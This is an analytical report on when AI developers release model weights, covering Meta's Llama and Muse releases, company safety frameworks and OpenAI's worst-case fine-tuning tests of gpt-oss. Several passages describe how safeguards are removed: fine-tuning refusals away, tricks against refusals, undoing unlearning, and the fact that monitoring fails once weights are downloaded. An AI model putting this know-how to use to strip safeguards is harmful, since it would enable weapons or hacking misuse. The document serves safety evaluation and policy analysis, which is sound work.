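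This objection is strong against the weapons study, where a refusal could have looked like a lack of knowledge. It is weaker against the automated hacking test, because Meta said the models failed because they lacked skill. But an attacker could still have trained the model further for hacking, and Meta reported no worst-case fine-tuning test.

Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) summarised the findings on the day of the release, saying the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift". Meta had not said beforehand how much uplift would be meaningful, or that it would withhold the weights if it found any.

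### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter the same day called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He described open source as "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He wrote that developers could adapt open models to their needs and run them without sending anyone their data. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check.

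In the letter, Zuckerberg was equally frank about Meta's own interests. Meta had spent years building apps for phones whose rules Apple controlled, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* took its headline from this argument, and he made the same complaint about mobile platforms the following year in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He also wanted Llama to become the industry standard, which he thought would require Meta's models to stay open "generation after generation". A standard attracts outside developers, whose tools Meta can then use. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced a licence change that served this aim by allowing developers to use Llama's output to improve other models.

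Finally, Meta's business did not depend on selling access to AI models. Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama therefore did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a less generous explanation from sceptics, who said that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to weaken the companies ahead of it.

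Both accounts explain why Meta published its weights in 2023 and 2024, and both depend on its position in the market. If Meta began selling access to its models, or took the lead, the same business reasoning could favour keeping the weights private even without new evidence of danger. The argument about concentrated power applies to any model, and more strongly to more powerful ones, so Meta can't use it to decide when to stop publishing weights.

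### Llama 4 Behemoth

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's goal for Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive, and that its goal for Llama 4 was to lead (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the release of two models, Scout and Maverick. In their model card, Meta described tests for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that the models posed no plausible risk of enabling catastrophic cyberattacks.

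Meta had produced both by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Releases New Llama 4 AI Models With Multimodal Design* (2025) reported that the larger model, Behemoth, had about two trillion weights and was still in training. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 and two other private models on several science and mathematics tests. In the announcement, quoted by Willison, he promised more details while training continued. At this point Meta's only stated reason for not publishing Behemoth was that it was unfinished.

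Meta never released the model. Press reports in the following months attributed this to disappointing performance, and public notes by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, give the same reason for Meta's decision to abandon it. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the goal Zuckerberg had given investors, since a flagship model that failed to lead would have embarrassed Meta.

In August 2025, AI Frontiers instead mentioned the delay alongside Zuckerberg's recent remark about "novel safety concerns" and presented those concerns as Meta's reason for withholding its most capable models. But Zuckerberg was writing about future superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and did not mention Behemoth. Meta announced no safety finding about Behemoth, so there is little basis for counting it as a model withheld on safety grounds.

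### Conditions for stopping

Zuckerberg had acknowledged a limit to openness before the 405B release, in a podcast dated April 18 (Zuckerberg and Patel, 2024, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*). According to a later summary, he said that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

Zuckerberg stated this condition three months before Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, early enough for it to have governed the decision. It rightly concerned the model's abilities rather than its commercial value, but it was too vague for anyone to show that Meta had broken it. Meta had trained the new model with almost 50 times as much computing as the largest Llama 2, and called it the first open model at the frontier. People could reasonably disagree about whether that was a significant change or the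 model was only better at the same tasks. Zuckerberg named no ability that would count and no test for detecting it, and he left the judgement to Meta.

The second statement came in July 2025, after Meta had published its more detailed Frontier AI Framework. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that Meta should still aim to empower people as much as possible.

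Nolan took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. The emphasis had changed since the 2024 letter, though Zuckerberg had already expressed this reservation in the April interview. As a condition, the new letter's promise to be careful was even less specific than his 2024 remark, in which he indicated what kind of event might stop a release. Meta could have cited the promise to justify either withholding or publishing the weights of Muse Spark, a later flagship model.

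## What do published safety frameworks say about releasing weights?

Meta had already published a safety framework by July 2025, when Zuckerberg promised only to be careful about open-sourcing. This policy named particular dangers and tied release decisions to levels of risk. Such frameworks became standard after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all have one. According to Zhang, nearly all the frameworks published by April 2026 had thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether developers would follow their frameworks under pressure is largely untested.

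A safety framework is the natural place for a developer to state in advance what would stop it from releasing a model's weights. Meta and OpenAI, which have both switched between releasing and withholding the weights of their main models, have written some rules on this. Anthropic wrote its policy with hosted models in mind.

### Meta's framework and its successor

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated April 7, 2026. In both, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, sets out "threat scenarios" that could lead to it, lists the abilities a model would need to help bring it about, and tests for those abilities. An outcome counts only if it is plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable.

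In one of the hacking scenarios, an AI system helps someone break into a network with ordinary security for its type, at much lower cost than without advanced AI, and the attack causes mass casualties or large financial losses. Another involves finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. A third is fraud on a huge scale. The biological and chemical scenarios range from small groups with little skill making known weapons to well-funded experts developing a new biological agent. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably test or monitor an AI system.

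Each model gets one of three risk levels, and Meta changed what follows from each:

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Meta also changed the main test for the upper two levels between 2025 and 2026, from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. The old wording meant that the scenario could hardly happen without the model, while the new wording means only that the model is a material factor. More models should therefore reach the high level, but the consequences of reaching it sound milder.

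Even under the old label, Meta could release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta's policy on critical-risk models changed more, from stopping development to continuing only if the risks are acceptable.

Meta's 2026 framework also covers more models than the 2025 version did. The 2025 version applied only to models more advanced than any in existence, so Meta could have published the weights of a model that merely matched its rivals without applying the framework. The 2026 version adds any model likely to be more capable than Meta's own earlier ones in a dangerous area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 calculations.

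*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticized Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, although the framework did not require Meta to publish one. Meta has since promised a report on every frontier release, open or closed. It has also said it would update the report if it moved a model from closed to open release.

Meta rates risk for each planned form of release. For hacking, it begins with simple challenges, such as getting into one vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta treats the model as high-risk and does not deploy it in that form until harder tests are finished. The rating stays high if, for example, the model takes over a realistic company network without setting off any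 alarms.

If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it first trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable anyone could make it. The same model could therefore be rated moderate-risk inside WhatsApp but high-risk as a download. This is the most specific rule on weights in either company's framework, and part of it is precise enough that a violation by Meta could be identified.

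### OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Both thresholds concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI cannot deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or make one from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has promised to stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

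Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights of an existing model counts as a new deployment if it makes the earlier safety reports out of date. In that case, OpenAI cannot reuse the approval it gave for ChatGPT. Its testers work with a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and they are also supposed to fine-tune it if the weights will be public.

OpenAI also planned for a competitor that releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, but only if:

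- doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to prove this.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, the company promises safeguards that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", but sets no separate rule for weights. OpenAI (2026) said its older framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

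Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had also added monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%. Such monitoring works only on hosted models, so it can't protect a model once its weights have been downloaded.

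### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of protections that a model of a given ability would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

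Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the company could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. Versions 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.1 (March 2025) had much of the same structure.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version, 3.0, introduced public safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) explained in April, with version 3.1, that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to. The latest version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on July 8 and has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

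This policy is mainly about protecting weights from theft. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included planting fake weights to catch intruders and requiring several people to approve access to the real ones. This focus makes sense for a company that sells hosted access, but rules against theft do not establish when a deliberate release would be acceptable.

### Why rules for hosted models leave a gap

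OpenAI lists three arguments it might use to show that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a High model: the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, OpenAI catches misuse through monitoring, or only people OpenAI trusts have access. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can no longer monitor use or restrict access, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

The framework contains no explicit ban on publishing the weights of a High model, though a strict reading implies that OpenAI could never do so. OpenAI calls its examples of safeguards illustrative and leaves its safety committee to judge whether the risk is sufficiently low. An outsider who knew that a model was High could reasonably guess that OpenAI would withhold its weights, but could not prove that publishing them would break the rules.

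Meta's minimum scores have a similar problem. To deploy a model above the moderate level for biology, Meta wants it to respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use standard tricks to get around its refusals. Meta offers these figures as an example and may raise them. They are meaningful for a chatbot on Meta's servers, but someone who downloaded a model that scores 95% could retrain it until it answers everything. Meta has committed to considering attackers who can retrain the model, but it has not published a minimum score for the model after retraining.

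Anthropic's 2024 plan for stronger safeguards had four layers, none of which would apply to a downloaded copy of the model: checks on who gets which kind of access, software that screens requests and answers in real time, slower analysis of past conversations, and rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

Thresholds are also harder to use for weights because test results are often unclear. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Developers can respond to an unclear result by adding safeguards to a hosted model and adjusting them later, but with weights they may have to withhold publication, which gives them a stronger reason to read the result favourably.

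### A framework written for open weights

In November 2026, five staff members of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and three from the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It is a companion to a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many protections in the general version, such as identity checks and API filters, depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model, so Tse and colleagues set out to replace them.

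They sort models into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained to do harm. The developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with extra protections. The developer releases the model in stages, gives it to vetted researchers, or hosts it while deciding about the weights.
- **Red.** The model crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable level of danger in an area such as biology or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

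Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody supervises them. They consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before release. They cite research that undid "unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also cite a finding that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and without them grows as models get larger.

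Where a threshold sits also depends on how well society can cope. A model that helps design dangerous DNA is less of a threat if DNA suppliers check every order. Taking such safeguards into account is reasonable for a product sold in one country, but published weights reach every country at once. The framework does not specify whether a developer should base the threshold on the best-prepared country or the worst-prepared one.

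The yellow zone is the weakest part. Staged release and vetting reduce the risk only until the developer publishes the weights. A yellow model should therefore have to meet the green standard before then, but Tse and colleagues do not clearly require this. Their example of good practice is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and the API, and finally to everyone as a download. The early stages would have reduced the final risk only if Z.AI had changed the model based on what it learned, or if defenders had used the time to prepare.

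Z.AI also has an interest in a framework that its own releases can satisfy, which makes the strictness of some of the rules more notable. For instance, Tse and colleagues want developers to review their thresholds periodically in case a series of small increases in risk has added up. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by about 63%, though no single release would look alarming.

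### Proposals for release in tiers

Sixteen months earlier, Özcan and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. They wanted developers to open a model only as far as they could show was safe. Most models would remain freely downloadable. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers with checked credentials. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

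They compare downloads limited to vetted users to UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive health data. Weights shared this way can still leak, as LLaMA's did. Sandboxes avoid this problem but rule out some research that requires the weights themselves.

The two proposals place the burden of proof differently. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that risks can be controlled before a model becomes more open. Tse and colleagues start from the benefits of open release and set the strictness of the checks by how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind gets lighter checks. The Brussels report leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and other experts, so a developer could not use it today to decide whether to release a particular model.

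Özcan and colleagues make a good case that somebody should set common standards. In 2025, Anthropic applied extra caution to its Claude Opus 4 model because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored better on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not measure weapons knowledge, as the report acknowledges, so this example shows that the companies behaved differently but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

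Zhang's paper on pre-release risk management, posted in August 2026, leaves staged release to future work and covers an earlier step, defining the imagined attacker in a safety test. Zhang wants developers to describe six things about this person or group before testing begins: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time.

Worst-case tests would be much easier to interpret if developers stated who they assume does the fine-tuning. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who may have no idea how to fine-tune a model. If the novice works alone, fine-tuning might seem irrelevant. If an expert has already posted a retrained copy online, the novice only has to download it. Tse and colleagues assume the second case, which is more realistic for published weights.

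### Comparing the rules

The rules of OpenAI and Meta are fairly close on testing and differ more in how they allow for rivals:

| Question | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Meta (version 2, April 2026) | Concordia AI and Z.AI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is publishing weights a separate decision? | Yes, if it makes earlier safety reports out of date | Yes, Meta rates each planned form of release | Yes, this is the framework's subject |
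| What blocks release? | High ability without sufficient safeguards | High or critical risk that safeguards cannot bring down to moderate | Crossing a red line |
| Are there tests without refusals and after fine-tuning? | Yes, both | Yes, both | Yes, with fine-tuning meant to do harm |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | The developer |
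| Can a rival's release change the result? | Yes, through a public exception | Yes, if Meta's comparison includes the rival's model | Yes, as part of an assessment of marginal risk |

In each case, the developer makes the final decision about its own model. OpenAI's board committee and Meta's board provide internal oversight.

The control group in Meta's uplift studies has only existing resources, which Meta defines to include existing AI models. Meta's baseline therefore rises as rivals publish better models. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

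### One model under two frameworks

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, has built a model called Heron. Larkfield asks groups of novices to solve 20 problems that someone making a known biological weapon would face. A competitor's open-weight model is already online, along with a copy that someone has retrained for biology.

| What the novices can use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
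| Tools available in 2021 | 5 |
| Heron before fine-tuning, with refusals removed | 6 |
| The competitor's retrained model | 13 |
| Heron after fine-tuning on biology | 14 |

Suppose also that Larkfield counts an improvement of five problems as dangerous. If Larkfield only hosts Heron and does not let customers fine-tune it, novices solve one more problem than they do with the 2021 tools, so Larkfield could offer the model under either company's rules.

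If Larkfield instead publishes the weights, it must consider the fine-tuned version of Heron. Under OpenAI's rules, it compares 14 problems with 5, and the gain of nine makes Heron High. Monitoring and vetting will not work once people can download the weights, and Heron's refusals will not survive retraining, so Larkfield should withhold the weights.

It could try to use the exception for rivals. It would have to confirm that the competitor's model was also High, argue that publishing Heron would add little to the overall risk, and announce that it was lowering its requirements. It would then have to show that Heron was better protected than the competitor's model, which would be difficult if the same few hours of fine-tuning removed the safeguards from both.

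Under Meta's rules, Larkfield could run an uplift study in which the control group uses the competitor's retrained model. The study would compare 14 with 13 and find a gain of one problem, so Larkfield could rate Heron moderate and publish the weights without invoking an exception. It would have to describe the study in the report that Meta's rules require for each frontier release. Unlike OpenAI's exception, however, Meta's rules would not require Larkfield to announce that it was lowering its requirements.

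Larkfield could reach a different result under Meta's rules, because Meta also compares models with human experts. If Heron matched the experts, Larkfield might rate it high risk regardless of what else was online. Whether the weights came out would then depend on which comparison Larkfield used, and Meta has not said which takes priority. If the competitor had never published its model, the control group would have solved about five problems, and Larkfield would have had to withhold Heron's weights under both sets of rules.

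## How did OpenAI decide that gpt-oss could be released?

On March 31, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an open-weight language model, the company's first since GPT-2. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, Altman promised that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, like any other model, and "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he also expected large companies and governments to use the model where they preferred to run one themselves.

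Altman did not say what the extra work would be, but OpenAI had suggested what it might involve a year earlier, when it wrote in a March 2024 comment to the NTIA that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The second version of the Preparedness Framework, published two weeks after Altman's announcement, made such fine-tuning part of OpenAI's testing.

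OpenAI then missed two release dates. It had planned to publish the model before the end of June. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that Altman attributed the first delay to unexpected progress by the research team, which he called "quite amazing". In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the release again without setting another date, saying the team needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quoted Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later, as it does with hosted ones.

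On August 5, a little over three weeks after the second delay, OpenAI released two models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence: gpt-oss-120b, with about 117 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b, with about 21 billion. The larger one runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Altman told the press that OpenAI wanted to get AI to as many people as possible, Fortune (2025) reported. In his launch statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, he also welcomed the prospect of the world building on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. These are reasons to publish some open model, while the case that this particular one was safe to publish rests on a worst-case fine-tuning test.

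### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. They objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the published version's behavior.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialised training material and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's best in-house training methods on a near-final version of the 120-billion-parameter model.

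OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. It then made a version specialised for biology, trained on relevant tasks with a web browser, and another for hacking, trained on security puzzles in a simulated computer. It left out the framework's third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, because it thought gpt-oss was far from the High level there and that a little more training would not close the gap.

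OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below High, using a version that did not refuse requests. For biology, it also used three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss but not these three rivals, although it used tricks to get past their refusals. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which made the comparison less favorable to release.

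### Results in biology

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. The results for the retrained gpt-oss were as follows:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | Above their score of about 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
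| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Above one expert score (63%), below another (80%) | About level | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | Below their score of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below their score of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

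On the written questions, the version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero, because it refused to answer. Retraining took it past the experts.

The retrained model and o3 scored almost the same on practical know-how, and the sources disagree about which did better. Wallace and colleagues put their retrained model one point ahead, while Zhang puts o3 1.2 points ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final version of the model, also ranks o3 first. Differences this small mean little because the margin of error on some of the tests is several points.

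SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it did not test them.

Overall, the altered model scored slightly below o3 and slightly above the best open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. That is a fair reading of the scores, but the judgement depends on how large an advance counts as significant.

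### Results in hacking

Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. On that test, the retrained model came within three percentage points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance.

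Wallace and colleagues also ran five simulated attacks on small computer networks. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided. The researchers had no scores from human hackers but expected a professional to complete all five.

OpenAI's explanation for the small gain in hacking ability is convincing. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals, which helped so much in biology, changed nothing. Web browsing did not help either, because the retrained model ignored the browser in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures had ordinary causes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and more training on hacking did not fix them.

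An attacker can also make repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Two conditions, written down at different times

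OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that an attacker could not raise gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

OpenAI set the High condition and committed to fine-tuning in its April framework, before it had any results for gpt-oss. But in biology the High level depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and none of the tests in the table measured novices' performance. Someone therefore had to decide which scores amounted to meaningful help, and OpenAI has not published the rule for that decision.

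The rule mattered because gpt-oss was close to the threshold. On the multiple-choice test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Whether a model counts as expert-level therefore depends on which of these two scores OpenAI uses as the standard. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

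OpenAI did not publicly make comparison with other open-weight models part of its release decision until August 5, when it announced that decision. In 2024 it had cited a lack of marginal risk from GPT-4 but had not made this a condition for publishing weights. Wallace and colleagues explain that they emphasized such comparisons more than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little about misuse after publishing the weights.

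OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison and added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released partway through the work. SecureBio had found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek's model. In internal follow-up tests, OpenAI found the two newer models competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Adding them was legitimate, since anyone could download both before gpt-oss came out. But it also made release easier to justify, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known beforehand which models it would use for comparison.

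OpenAI presented the later condition as an additional requirement for a model it had already found to be below High, so it would be unfair to treat it as an excuse for releasing one that had failed the earlier condition. But the company never said it would have withheld gpt-oss if the answer had been yes.

### What outside reviewers found

OpenAI sent an early draft of the method to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added training material on faulty lab procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not online for a model to have memorised.

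One reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. METR (2025) points out that o3 had beaten the expert score on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case that o3, and therefore a model slightly less capable than o3, was not High. o3 later scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench too, which gave OpenAI's case some independent support.

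METR made 17 of the recommendations and called six of them urgent. It believes OpenAI carried out five of those six. The other was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. In the model card, OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented and says it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR disagrees because OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would need to exceed and had described the decision as a "holistic process".

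When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. If the thresholds exist as described, OpenAI set a specific condition in advance, but outsiders cannot check whether gpt-oss met it. METR suggested that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

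The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The examples METR saw came from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini, a hosted model. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of the draft and the published paper on these same thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change.

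### What the test could miss

An attacker may have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI responds that it used its own strongest techniques, which few attackers could match, on a model that had already gone through extensive training of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking model, and none added more than four percentage points. This is good evidence about attackers at the time, but weaker evidence about attackers a few years later, who will have the same weights and newer methods.

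Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other ways they may have underestimated the model. Their training material was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing an attack among several AI agents or adding specialist software. They also did not test gpt-oss in combination with other models. Their comparison with o3 partly addresses this, because they used a version without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, but it does not show what someone could do with both models together.

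OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data, but an attacker could try to train gpt-oss on it. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini instead of attempting this. The two models had similar general ability, but o4-mini had been trained on about twice as much biology data. They did about equally well on biology questions. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore make no quick gains by adding biology data. But the result also suggests that reducing the biology data had given OpenAI little protection.

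OpenAI's test deliberately excluded attackers with more resources than its hypothetical attacker, and anyone with such resources who might help an attacker by accident. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider these cases. As an example of accidental help, METR describes a biology company that retrains gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate purposes and publishes the resulting model, which others then misuse.

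Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to the High level, so they want developers to check absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. Open-weight models did improve quickly, and Zhang notes that by December 2025 a DeepSeek model was scoring higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning tests.

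Other critics thought OpenAI was too cautious. AI Frontiers argued that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's best hosted models, including GPT-5, which followed two days later. It said OpenAI and Meta were settling on an unstated rule that open models must stay behind the frontier, and were using speculative risks to justify it. The pattern is real, but OpenAI's documents do not state such a rule. They compare gpt-oss's dangerous capabilities with o3's because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. A model that beat o3 at mathematics but not at biology could have passed the same test, though OpenAI has not said whether it would have released such a model.

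### Later open-weight models

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss, also in two sizes, that it had fine-tuned to judge whether text breaks a policy supplied by the user. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case test. It explained in the technical report that it had added no biology or hacking data, so its earlier findings still applied.

Skipping the test is reasonable for a modified copy of a model that anyone could already download, because an attacker would gain little by starting from the new version. That reason would not apply to a newly trained model with greater abilities.

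## Why did Meta withhold Muse Spark and later publish a version of it?

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from the lab it had set up after Llama 4. Meta had made the weights of its main models downloadable since Llama 2, but it kept Muse Spark's private. In October it published the weights of a newer version as Muse Spark Open, but not those of its strongest model, Muse Wonder.

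| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | What Meta said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Private | It planned to release a version under an open-source licence |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Private | Outside developers could now use the model through an API |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion weights) | Public | AI should be in everyone's hands, and the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks |
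| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Private | It had not decided about the weights |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder | Private | It generally keeps its most advanced technology closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion weights) | Public | The model had extra safety training and met Meta's thresholds for release |

### Biological risk and the April launch

Muse Spark launched in the Meta AI app and on its website. *Life After Llama*, an article about the launch, notes that selected partners could also try an API, and that Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported on launch day that Meta planned to release a version as open source.

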